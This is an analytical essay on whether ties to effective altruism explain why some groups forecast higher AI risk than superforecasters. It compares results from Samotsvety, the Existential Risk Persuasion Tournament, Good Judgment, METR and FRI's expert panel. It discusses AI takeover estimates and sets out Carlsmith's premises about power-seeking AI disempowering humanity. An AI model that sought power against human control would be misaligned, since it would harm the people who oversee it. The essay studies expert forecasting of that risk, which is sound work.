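Five people are too few to represent everyone outside effective altruism well, and trimming leaves only three forecasts in each aggregate. In the earlier example with forecasts from 4% to 50%, one person changing their answer from 24% to 40% would raise the aggregate from 14% to 17%, undoing more than a third of the 0.72 units.

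The range of forecasts gives a rough idea of how often chance would produce a difference this large. The forecasts ran from 3% to 91.5%, a range of 5.9 units of log-odds. If they followed a bell curve, a range that wide among eleven people would suggest a standard deviation of about 1.8. Splitting such a team at random into groups of five and six would produce a difference of at least 1.3 units, in either direction, about one time in four. The real forecasts may have been less spread out, since Lifland said most answers on a few questions were fairly close together, with one or two outliers at each end. In that case, a difference of 1.3 units would be harder to attribute to chance.

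Leaving out the engaged members had the same effect on the second danger question, but this adds little to the evidence about effective altruists in general. The same people answered both questions, and anyone who expects a takeover will probably also expect an existential catastrophe, so the agreement suggests that members answered consistently.

Individual forecasts were also fairly tentative. Lifland gave a 35% chance of a takeover by 2100 but said that his estimate could end up anywhere from 10% to 90% after more thought and discussion. On the log-odds scale, that range is about six times as wide as the adjustment for affiliation.

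The five were also not complete outsiders. Most had hardly engaged with effective altruism before they joined Samotsvety, but one already shared the movement's outlook without being part of the community, and several had become more involved by the time of the survey. If that involvement made them more worried, their 14% is higher than people with no ties to the movement would have forecast. The comparison would then understate the total effect of affiliation, but the part it misses would come from influence rather than selection.

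The comparison could also overstate selection, because the highly engaged members may have known more about AI. About five of the eleven forecasters had some expertise in the subject, but Samotsvety does not say which group they belonged to. If most were among the six effective altruists, excluding those six would also have removed much of the team's knowledge of AI. Publishing each person's forecast with their affiliation and expertise would have helped to separate their effects, although with eleven people the result would still have been uncertain.

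### Later forecasts

Samotsvety has not repeated the split. In January 2023, the research organisation Epoch asked the team to update its forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Eight members responded, and Samotsvety reported an average probability of 81% for AGI by 2100, up from 73% the previous September. A new definition of AGI may explain part of the change. It required an AI to pass as human under hostile questioning while competing with highly knowledgeable people. The update did not cover danger from AI or give separate figures for members outside effective altruism.

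The team attributed the increase to members spending more time on the arguments and using the latest AI systems, and to some moving away from methods that predict AGI from general historical patterns. Members had also discussed how much to worry about selection in the arguments they were hearing. The increase was about half a unit of log-odds in four months, not much smaller than the 0.72-unit change from leaving out the highly engaged effective altruists. In such a small team, changes of mind can easily affect the forecast as much as membership does.

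In October 2024, Samotsvety forecast the risk of a much nearer and milder AI disaster. Samotsvety (2024) put a 10% chance on AI causing more than a million deaths in a single year within the next ten years. Six people gave forecasts of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, and the 10% comes from the geometric mean of all their odds. Dropping the 1% and the 40%, as Lifland did in 2022, would have made it 11%.

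The question counted deaths from wars fought with AI, as well as from misuse and takeover. One forecaster gave a 40% chance that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive within ten years. They gave a 70% chance of a million deaths if it did and 20% if it did not, or 40% overall. A forecaster can reach a high number this way without much fear of misaligned AI, so the result can't be compared directly with forecasts on the takeover question.

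The 2024 exercise did not record anyone's affiliation, and only four of its seven contributors had been among the eleven in 2022. It also seems to have involved less work. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version, *how likely are various precursors of existential risk*, one reply described the exercise as "pretty casual" in some ways and said it was easy to imagine a version with ten or a hundred times the effort. The six forecasts show that the team still disagreed widely, as the highest odds were about 66 times the lowest. As of February 2026, the posts listed on Samotsvety's website included no later forecast of AI risk.

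## Who took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

During the same months of the XPT, AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The experts put it at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. FRI also asked participants whether they had ever been to an effective altruism meetup, and far more of the experts had. Those answers make it possible to estimate how much of the gap could be due to affiliation with effective altruism.

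### How FRI recruited the two groups

To find experts, FRI contacted organisations working on existential risk, university departments and company research labs, and it advertised on blogs and Twitter. FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, said in an interview that FRI also asked its professional contacts to pass on the invitation (Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024). About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently judged the applicants' publications and work histories, and a third settled disagreements after a group discussion.

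FRI accepted 80 of the applicants, about one in six. It wanted more experts on the risks with more questions, so AI got the largest share, with 32 experts. Another 12 specialized in biological risks, 12 in nuclear war, 9 in climate change and 15 in long-run risks in general. Some of the experts were well-published AI researchers, while others were graduate students or worked at think tanks.

Karger calls the experts "a convenience sample", meaning that FRI took people who were within reach and willing to spend four months forecasting. He said they were more associated with effective altruism, and perhaps younger, than the people most readers would think of as experts. He would have preferred to sample from a defined list of perhaps 2,000 people. Katja Grace's surveys at AI Impacts similarly start from a list of authors of computer science papers. People still decide whether to answer such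 surveys, but readers know which population the respondents came from.

FRI approached many of the superforecasters personally and posted on the forum where they discuss new projects. Three told Karger that they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. As Rodriguez and Harris report, he concluded that the superforecasters who joined might be more worried than superforecasters in general. He thought the experts who joined might be less worried than experts in general, because the most worried may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend 50 hours forecasting them.

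Both effects would make the gap in the XPT smaller than the gap between experts and superforecasters at large, whereas self-selection would have to widen the gap to explain it. But the evidence is weak, since we can infer little from three refusals about the superforecasters who accepted. Karger also doubted that many of the most worried experts had stayed away, because the XPT experts' forecasts were close to those in earlier studies of expert opinion, though those studies also relied on volunteers.

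A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested that self-selection could have widened the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts. Superforecasters are used to tournaments, but spending four months on one is odd for an academic. The experts who agreed may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. The commenter proposed giving the participants personality tests and adding a third group to the same tournament, made up of academics from unrelated fields. If those academics also gave high forecasts, willingness to take part would explain more of the gap than expertise does.

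The tournament had 169 participants, almost certainly 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The full report by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gives 80 experts, and its counts for the five specialties add up to 80, which leaves 89 superforecasters. Williams's post with FRI gives the same numbers, but FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and the summary of AI posts by FRI reverse them.

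### The forecasts

Participants first made their forecasts privately. They then worked in teams with people from their own group, and later in mixed teams of experts and superforecasters. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. The table gives median forecasts from the end of the tournament. The expert medians for AI and nuclear war include only specialists in each field, while those for extinction from any cause include all experts.

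| Forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio of odds | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.3 | 1.8 |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about AI than about nuclear war in percentage points, but the gaps between their extinction forecasts for the two risks are almost the same size in log-odds. If the experts' forecasts were high mainly because effective altruists worry about AI, the log-odds gap should be much smaller for nuclear war, which the movement generally considers less of a threat to human survival.

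Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement was surprised by the nuclear experts' forecast for this reason. In *The Precipice*, a book popular with effective altruists, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over the next century. The nuclear experts' forecast for extinction alone was more than five times as high, so adopting Ord's estimate would have lowered it.

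A simpler explanation is that experts of all kinds tend to worry about the danger they study, either because worried people choose to study it or because studying it teaches them things others don't know. The experts weren't pessimistic about everything, since they and the superforecasters gave nearly identical forecasts of about 0.004% for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. Karger thinks they agreed because the historical record gives a reasonable idea of how often such events happen. There were only 12 nuclear experts, so their median is a weak basis for conclusions about experts in general.

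The two groups also disagreed about how much AI will change the economy. According to Rodriguez and Harris, the AI experts gave a 25% chance that global economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In log-odds, this gap is even wider than their gap on extinction. They disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive. The experts expected it in 2046 and the superforecasters in 2060.

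The XPT superforecasters doubted that AI would transform the economy in the first place, whereas Samotsvety's members disagreed about how dangerous AI would be, not whether it would become powerful. If affiliation explained both disagreements, one would expect them to be more alike. The comparison is loose, because AI could transform the world without ever producing economic growth of 15% in a year.

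Even if AGI or transformative AI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at only about 1%. Doubts about whether AI will become powerful therefore don't fully explain their low forecast, either.

### Who had been to an effective altruism meetup

FRI's report on the tournament says that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism (EA) meetup. If everyone answered the question, that is about 34 experts and 8 superforecasters. Attendance is a crude measure of affiliation because it counts people who went once out of curiosity and misses people who read the EA Forum every day but have never gone to a meetup.

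The 42% also covers all 80 experts, while the 3% forecast for extinction comes only from the 32 AI experts. Anywhere from none to all of those 32 could have been to a meetup, because the other 48 experts could include all 34 attendees or only two. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, but FRI does not appear to have published it or any forecasts broken down by attendance.

In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. This difference of 33 percentage points is the same as the difference in meetup attendance, so any part of the gap that could be attributed to meetups could equally be attributed to this work. We can't tell from the group totals which of the two matters.

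### How much affiliation could explain on average

Suppose that people who had been to a meetup gave higher odds of extinction than people who hadn't, by the same factor in both groups. Suppose also that the experts and superforecasters didn't differ in any other way that affected their forecasts. If D is the difference in average log-odds between attendees and everyone else, then

gap between experts and superforecasters = (0.42 − 0.09) × D

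The gap on extinction from AI is 2.09 units, so D would have to be 2.09/0.33, or about 6.3. The attendees' odds would then be more than 500 times those of other participants. Meetup attendees would typically put the chance of extinction at about 55%, and other participants at about 0.2%. A difference that large between the two groups seems implausible.

Samotsvety's forecasts imply a much smaller difference. Its highly engaged effective altruists gave odds of a takeover about 3.7 times as high as its other members did. The same factor in the XPT would produce a gap of 0.43 units, about a fifth of the actual gap. The factor is uncertain. If it were eight, affiliation would explain about a third of the gap, but the factor could also be lower than 3.7, since many people who have been to a meetup are not highly engaged.

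These results depend on what share of the AI experts had been to a meetup, which is unknown. If all 32 had, their share would exceed the superforecasters' by 91 points instead of 33. Attendees' odds would then need to be only about ten times those of others to explain the whole gap, and odds 3.7 times as high would explain 57% of it. If only 9% of the AI experts had attended, the same share as among the superforecasters, affiliation would explain none of the gap.

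The forecast for extinction from any cause avoids this problem because the 42% and the 6% forecast both describe the experts as a whole. Attendees' odds would have to be about 270 times those of others to explain the whole gap in that forecast, and a factor of 3.7 would explain a little under a quarter of it. This suggests that the result isn't just a product of mixing up two sets of experts, though it doesn't settle the question for AI in particular.

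### How much affiliation could explain with medians

FRI published medians, but the calculation above treats them as averages of log-odds. The two are the same when forecasts are spread evenly around the middle, but otherwise they can differ widely. Because the published figures are medians, affiliation could in principle explain much more than it does in that calculation.

If 42 of 100 experts had been to a meetup and all 42 gave forecasts above the group's median, the other eight of the 50 forecasts above the median would come from the 58 non-attendees. The experts' median would then be at about the 86th percentile of the non-attendees' forecasts. If only nine of 100 superforecasters had been to a meetup and all nine were above their group's median, 41 of the 91 non-attendees would also be above it, so the median would be at about the 55th percentile of the non-attendees' forecasts.

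Both published medians could therefore come from groups whose non-attendees had the same views. For this to happen, about 55% of non-attendees would have to forecast below 0.38%, and 86% below 3%. If their log-odds followed a bell curve, its standard deviation would be about 2.2. That isn't far-fetched, since Samotsvety's range of answers on AI takeover suggested about 1.8. Even with a standard deviation of 1.8, the two medians could differ by 1.7 log-odds units, or 83% of the gap.

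The two methods give such different answers because an average depends on how far apart the forecasts are, while a median depends only on how many there are on each side. Suppose every attendee in both groups forecast just over 3%, while the non-attendees' forecasts were centred on 0.29% with the spread of 2.2 just described. The attendees' odds would be about 11 times those of a typical non-attendee, and the medians would be 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, as in the XPT. But the groups' average log-odds would differ by only 0.78 units, or 37% of the gap in medians. The extra attendees among the experts move the median across a range that contains few forecasts, where each additional person shifts it a lot.

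This case is possible, but its assumptions are extreme. No attendee among the experts could have given a forecast of 3% or below. If attendees' and non-attendees' forecasts overlapped more, the median would behave much like the average. For example, if both groups had a spread of 1.8 and the attendees' odds were 3.7 times as high, the medians would differ by about 0.44 units, again roughly a fifth of the gap.

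Affiliation could explain the whole gap only if nearly all the worried participants and almost none of the unworried ones were affiliated, or if meetup attendees gave far higher odds than everyone else. If effective altruists in the XPT differed from other participants about as much as they did in Samotsvety, affiliation would explain around a fifth of the gap, or up to about half if nearly all the AI experts had been to a meetup.

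### Data that would settle the question

The Forecasting Research Institute has released anonymised data from the tournament. Its *xpt-lib* lists files with the forecasts, the experts' specialties and the superforecasters' user IDs, but no file with participants' answers about meetups or their work on existential risk. Outsiders can therefore compare AI experts with nuclear experts, or check how widely the forecasts varied, but they apparently can't compare participants who attended meetups with those who didn't.

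FRI replaced exact submission times with calendar dates to protect participants' anonymity. Because there were only 32 AI experts, publishing each person's history with effective altruism might make some of them identifiable. FRI could instead publish four medians, splitting both the AI experts and the superforecasters by whether they had attended an effective altruism event. The median for the superforecasters who had attended would be unreliable, because there were only about eight of them.

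The most useful comparison would be between the non-attendees in the two groups. If the AI experts who had never attended a meetup also put extinction at about 3%, affiliation could not be the main explanation for the gap. If they put it at about 0.4%, affiliation would account for nearly all of the gap, though it might reflect knowledge of the subject. To investigate that, FRI would also need to compare attendees and non-attendees who had worked on existential risk for similar lengths of time, and ideally to know when each person first became worried.

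FRI's survey of several hundred members of the public offers a rough comparison. FRI recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, much closer to the AI experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%. Effective altruism is a small movement, so few of these people are likely to have been involved in it. Apparently, a group can produce a forecast like the AI experts' without including many effective altruists.

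However, the public's forecast depended heavily on how FRI asked the question. When FRI showed people a list of rare events with their probabilities, the median fell from 2% to one in 30 million. Rodriguez and Harris report that in follow-up work, several people chose the lowest number on the list. The public's original 2% may have meant little more than "unlikely".

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), replying in a personal capacity to comments on its announcement, thought the experts and superforecasters would be less affected, because most of the experts had already considered these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that "less affected" could still mean a change of several orders of magnitude. When Karger gave his interview, FRI had not yet tried the experiment on either group.

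### Doubts about the superforecasters

Some XPT participants have questioned whether everyone in the low-estimate group belonged there. One wrote that FRI had apparently counted him as a superforecaster, "but I'm really not". Another had the impression that the selection was not very strict. If the group included many ordinary forecasters, its 0.38% estimate would carry less weight as a forecast by people with proven skill.

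FRI describes the selection differently. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the superforecasters came from Tetlock's earlier work, which fits FRI's strict definition of the term. The first participant was only reporting how he thought FRI had classified him. The public data list participants by anonymous user ID, so outsiders can't check which account is right.

Wrongly including a few people among the superforecasters would not have changed the group's median much. If 10 of the 89 did not belong and all 10 gave forecasts below the median, removing them would move the median up by five places. With a spread of about 2.2 units of log-odds, that would raise it by roughly 0.3 units, from 0.38% to about 0.5%. Removing 10 from above the median would lower it by a similar amount. There is also little reason to expect the less accurate forecasters to be on one side of the median, because the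 Forecasting Research Institute later found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

A more common complaint was that people didn't put in much effort. The participant who said he wasn't a superforecaster estimated that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and recalled someone who argued that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another participant had seen people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically inconsistent. Others blamed the format. Someone who commented on FRI's announcement had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten most of their reasoning.

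The complaints came from both sides of the argument. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, couldn't persuade sceptical teammates to look closely at recent AI progress, which many of them took for hype. A participant who was sceptical about AI risk thought most of the worried people understood machine learning only superficially. One of the biology experts admitted going along with everyone else's forecasts on AI. That wouldn't affect the AI experts' 3% forecast, but it is a reason to be careful with AI forecasts from the experts as a whole.

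Karger had read the discussions as they happened, and he agreed that their quality varied. He found some excellent, while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. But he told Rodriguez and Harris that critics can always object that participants should have spent more time. He said the XPT had got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any other study of these risks, and that he had seen good work from both groups. With hindsight, he would have asked fewer questions and given the debates more structure.

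Lack of effort doesn't obviously explain why the superforecasters' estimate was low. People who give a question little thought often choose a round number such as 1% or 5%, and either would have raised the median. The Prolific respondents probably spent much less time on their answers than the superforecasters, and they said 2%. Lack of effort more plausibly explains why the disagreement persisted, because people who barely read each other's arguments had little reason to change their minds.

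### Differences in who dropped out

The experts were much more likely than the superforecasters to drop out. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters, which would leave about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. If the AI experts dropped out at the same rate as the other experts, about 16 of them finished.

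In private forecasts made at the start and end of the tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger suggested that the experts might have been persuaded, or that news about AI safety during those months might have reassured them. He was wary of making too much of the change, even though it was statistically significant assuming people's forecasts were independent.

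Dropout could have the same effect without anyone changing their mind. As an invented example, suppose 12 of the 32 AI experts began with forecasts of 3% or less, 4 were between 3% and 6%, and 16 were above 6%. The median would be about 6%. If 4 of the 12 least worried and 12 of the other 20 left, 8 of the remaining 16 would be at or below 3%, and the median would fall to about 3%.

Karger accepted that dropout was a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but he was not too worried about its effect on the final forecasts. Those who stayed didn't change their minds much, and he thought those who left wouldn't have either. But this doesn't explain why the AI experts' median forecast halved. If hardly anyone changed their mind, an obvious possibility is that the more worried experts left. FRI could check this by comparing the first forecasts of the AI experts who left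 with those of the experts who stayed.

The private forecasts avoid most of this problem, because participants made them before most of the dropouts had left and before seeing anyone else's. The two groups already disagreed then, before the tournament could influence them, and the gap of 2.5 units of log-odds was wider than at the end. With the same 33-point difference in meetup attendance, about 17% of the gap would be explained if attendees' odds were 3.7 times those of others. Their odds would have to be more than 2,000 times those of others to explain all of it.

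## Superforecasters who were invited to judge AI risk

When an organiser picks the forecasters and gives them all the same questions, worried people can't raise the estimate by signing up or by answering only the questions that interest them. They may still be more likely than others to accept an invitation. Since 2022, Good Judgment, METR and FRI have each asked invited superforecasters about AI risk, and FRI also compared the experts who joined its panel with those it had invited.

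### Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's report

In September 2022, Good Judgment collected 21 superforecasters' reviews of Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the report that Samotsvety's members had discussed. The company labelled ten of the reviewers AI experts and eleven non-experts. The reviewers first gave their probabilities alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the reviewers could challenge each other and where other superforecasters added forecasts, and it held a final round in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the results.

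The FTX Future Fund, part of the foundation that had put questions to Samotsvety, started the project. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes and Carlsmith's employer, took over after FTX collapsed. It recommended a $231,000 contract but does not say what individuals earned or how long they worked. Divided among the 21 reviewers, the contract would come to $11,000 each, but it presumably also covered Good Judgment's own work and the later forecasters.

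Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that can plan and understand their strategic situation.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
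4. Some systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The last two columns below give medians calculated from the individual forecasts of September 2022. The figure for non-experts in the bottom row covers the eight who gave a single number.

| Premise | Carlsmith | All superforecasters, May 2023 | AI experts, first round | Non-experts, first round |
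|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 89.5% | 82% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 65% | 40% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 40% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 13.5% | 10% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 20% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 1% | 0.15% | 0.35% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. They expected powerful AI to arrive, companies to want it, and the alignment problem to be hard. But they doubted that the resulting failures would be very damaging. They doubted most that the failures would grow until humanity lost control, a step they gave one-eighth the probability Carlsmith did.

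The superforecasters also disagreed with Carlsmith about whether a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. He considers this largely a question of philosophy, so he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. The reviewers were also divided, with medians of 20% for the AI experts and 95% for the non-experts. But the disagreement comes mainly from the first five probabilities, which multiply to about 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

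The 1% figure is rough. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2%, and some individuals' answers are much less consistent. One AI expert gave six probabilities that multiply to 0.4%, then put the overall risk at 15%. Critics of Carlsmith's method worry that a long chain of premises leads people to give low numbers, for example because they don't fully grasp that each step assumes the previous ones have happened.

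The AI experts' median estimate was 0.15%, slightly lower than the non-experts' 0.35%. If ignorance of AI had kept the superforecasters' estimates down, the experts' estimates would probably have been higher than the non-experts'. The difference between the medians means little, though, because there were only ten experts and they disagreed widely. Three put the risk below 0.00001%, and another three put it at 5% or more.

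### The same report, read by two groups

Reading Carlsmith's report evidently doesn't lead every good forecaster to a high estimate. According to Lifland, almost everyone at Samotsvety put at least a 5% chance on power-seeking AI disempowering humanity by 2070. But of the 20 Good Judgment reviewers who gave probabilities for all of the first five premises, only two gave ones that multiply to 5% or more. The reviewers' overall estimates were somewhat higher, but only five of the 18 who gave a single number put the chance of existential catastrophe at 5% or more.

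Good Judgment also asked a question that didn't use the chain of premises. The superforecasters gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Samotsvety had given 38% on a similar question, and its five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism gave 23%. Leaving out the highly engaged members closes about a third of the gap between the two groups in log-odds (0.72 of 2.26). The remaining five still gave odds nearly five times as high as the superforecasters'. The questions differed in that Samotsvety could count catastrophes that didn't involve losing control, while Good Judgment's question allowed more time.

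Something other than affiliation therefore separated two groups of skilled forecasters who had read the same text. The groups had also worked differently, with Samotsvety's members discussing the report together over several weeks and Good Judgment's reviewers beginning alone. After the discussion and the final round, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.3% to 1%. It could have risen because they persuaded each other, because new forecasters joined, or because OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime.

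Good Judgment's reviewers chose to take the work, so the superforecasters most dismissive of AI risk may have declined. The client might also have influenced the reviewers, but anyone who wanted to please a funder worried about AI would have given a higher risk estimate. One reader of Carlsmith's write-up on the Effective Altruism Forum called the review an outside check on what big effective altruist organisations believe, but noted that some of the superforecasters might be effective altruists themselves.

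The superforecasters' judgments did not change Carlsmith's mind much. He found their written reviews unpersuasive, was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on distant events, and already knew that many thoughtful people worried less than he did. He accepted that he had to lower his estimate at least a little, since he would have raised it if they had given high numbers. He also suggested that good forecasters may be better mainly at judging how much each consideration matters, which is hard to convey in writing. If so, a forecaster could understand the subject well and still write an unconvincing review.

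Carlsmith took Good Judgment's review and the XPT as evidence that superforecasters give lower estimates than he does even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. Complaints about shallow discussion in the XPT apply less to Good Judgment's review, because the reviewers had to respond to a detailed argument one premise at a time.

### METR's survey on AI acceleration

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with FRI to survey ten superforecasters and eight experts about what would happen if AI automated its own development (METR, 2025). METR invited experts who had either done technical research in AI or forecast its progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, another a master's degree in a related field, and three more had research experience in machine learning. All eight had some experience forecasting AI trends.

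One question was whether AI progress would become about three times as fast. METR measured progress in "effective compute", which combines spending on computing power with improvements in method. If developers use twice as much computing power, and better methods halve the amount needed for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold. Forecasters gave the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

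The experts gave this a 20% chance and the superforecasters 8%. When both groups supposed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, their medians were almost the same, at 20.5% and 18%. So the superforecasters were willing to expect rapid progress given the right evidence.

The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, using measures such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. That is a difference of at least 3.8 units of log-odds, compared with 1.1 for the question about acceleration. When asked to suppose that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, both groups raised their forecasts by similar factors, and most of the gap remained.

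The superforecasters also gave a median of 0.15% for human extinction by 2100, which FRI's full write-up describes as an intuitive impression, not a detailed forecast. The XPT superforecasters had given 0.38% for extinction from AI, but the lower figure is not strong evidence that superforecasters had become less worried, because the median of ten people depends on the two middle answers. METR warns that some of the survey's medians are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

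The experts in this survey don't represent AI researchers in general well, as METR acknowledges. People who spend their time forecasting AI progress probably think it matters a great deal. METR chose the experts for their forecasting experience, so it may have recruited worried people without any of them volunteering.

Some of the gap may also come from how participants understood the questions. The experts generally assumed that threefold acceleration implied AGI, and that AGI would change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on the first point and sceptical about the second, because they expected physical limits and human intervention to limit such a change.

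### How FRI recruited a panel from lists

Karger had said he would rather have drawn the XPT's experts from a defined list of people. FRI did roughly that for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that began in June 2025 and repeats about once a month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), FRI compiled lists of computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers from sources including citation counts, papers at leading conferences and the staff of prominent institutions. Invitees could also recommend others, but FRI accepted only those who met its standards.

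Of the 4,013 people on the lists, 280 (7%) took part in at least one of the first three surveys. Policy researchers were about three times as likely to take part as people from industry. People recommended by invitees brought the panel to 339 experts. FRI paid them about $167 per survey, and they spent a median of 44 minutes on each. The number who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, then by only 4%.

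FRI found its superforecasters through Good Judgment. It invited 67, and 60 took part, so there was little room for selection at this stage, though Good Judgment may have suggested people who were already interested. FRI paid them half as much as the experts, and they spent twice as long on each survey, with a median of 90 minutes. FRI also recruited about 1,400 members of the public, mostly people who had worked hard on its earlier online studies, and weighted their answers to match the US population.

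FRI could use the lists to measure directly whether effective altruists are more likely to accept an invitation. About 14% of the invited experts had ties to the movement, compared with 28% of those who took part, so an affiliated expert was about 2.3 times as likely to join as an unaffiliated one. FRI's definition of affiliation included anyone whose work focused on AI safety or existential risk, so it probably captures worry about AI better than the XPT's question about meetups did. Employees of top AI companies were less likely to join than other invitees, making up 18% of those invited but only 8% of participants.

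Murphy and colleagues then gave affiliated experts less weight to make the sample more like the lists, which hardly changed the results. But the early surveys covered progress, adoption and social effects, not mass death, and affiliation may matter more for forecasts of catastrophe. If affiliated experts gave odds 3.7 times as high as the others, as in Samotsvety, their extra 14 percentage points of the sample would raise the average log-odds by only 0.18, turning a forecast of 2% into 2.4%. With odds ten times as high, the 2% would become 2.7%.

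Weighting can't correct for differences that FRI did not record, and the 93% who did not take part could differ from the participants in such ways. If the most worried economists were also the most likely to accept, and had no ties to effective altruism, the adjusted sample would still overrepresent worried economists. Open Philanthropy also helped pay for this project, which might attract people who share its concerns or put off people who don't.

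### The panel's forecasts of catastrophe

FRI asked the panel about catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It defined catastrophe almost exactly as the XPT had, but asked forecasters to suppose that AI progress would be slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

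| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Without either assumption, the experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, as quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

The XPT's AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12%. LEAP's experts gave a lower figure even when assuming rapid AI progress. Assuming slow progress, they gave 2%, close to the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%. This suggests that the XPT recruited unusually worried experts. The comparison is rough, because LEAP also includes economists and policy researchers and the surveys were almost four years apart. But AI improved a great deal in those years, which one might have expected to raise the forecasts.

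The superforecasters seemed willing to predict harm from AI. They gave a median probability of 70% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. FRI's highlights give catastrophe medians only for the experts, so they don't show whether superforecasters and experts still disagreed about mass death.

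### Neutrality or unfamiliarity

One reason to trust low estimates from invited superforecasters is that most of them have no stake in the debate. They don't work on AI safety, and the Good Judgment reviewers gave low estimates even though their client believed the danger was real. But the superforecasters may have known too little about AI to see why others worried.

Ignorance of AI progress is a weak explanation for the later surveys. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts expect it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The superforecasters' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, since they gave it an 80% chance of arriving and, if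 it does, even odds of arriving by that year. Good Judgment's superforecasters had given 40% for 2070. The definitions and the people differ, but superforecasters now seem to expect AGI decades sooner.

The superforecasters also moved closer to the experts on how important AI would be by 2040. FRI asked both groups to rate this in 2025 and again nine months later, in 2026, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade and 8 the technology of a century. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which closed more than half of the gap. This fits the view that superforecasters had been too cautious about AI in 2022 and have since corrected themselves.

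The superforecasters may still have been right about the danger. The Good Judgment reviewers accepted most of Carlsmith's premises about technology and still gave a low estimate. METR's superforecasters gave far lower estimates than the experts even when both groups assumed that progress had sped up. If the superforecasters were unfamiliar with anything, it was probably the arguments about what very capable AI would do. But they may have understood those arguments and found them weak, and we can't tell which from a median.

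Forecasts also depend on where the forecaster starts. Forecasters who start from the historical record, which contains nothing like an AI takeover, will tend to give a very low probability, while those who start from what a superintelligent system could physically do will tend to give a higher one. This difference can arise even if neither group was worried or complacent beforehand.

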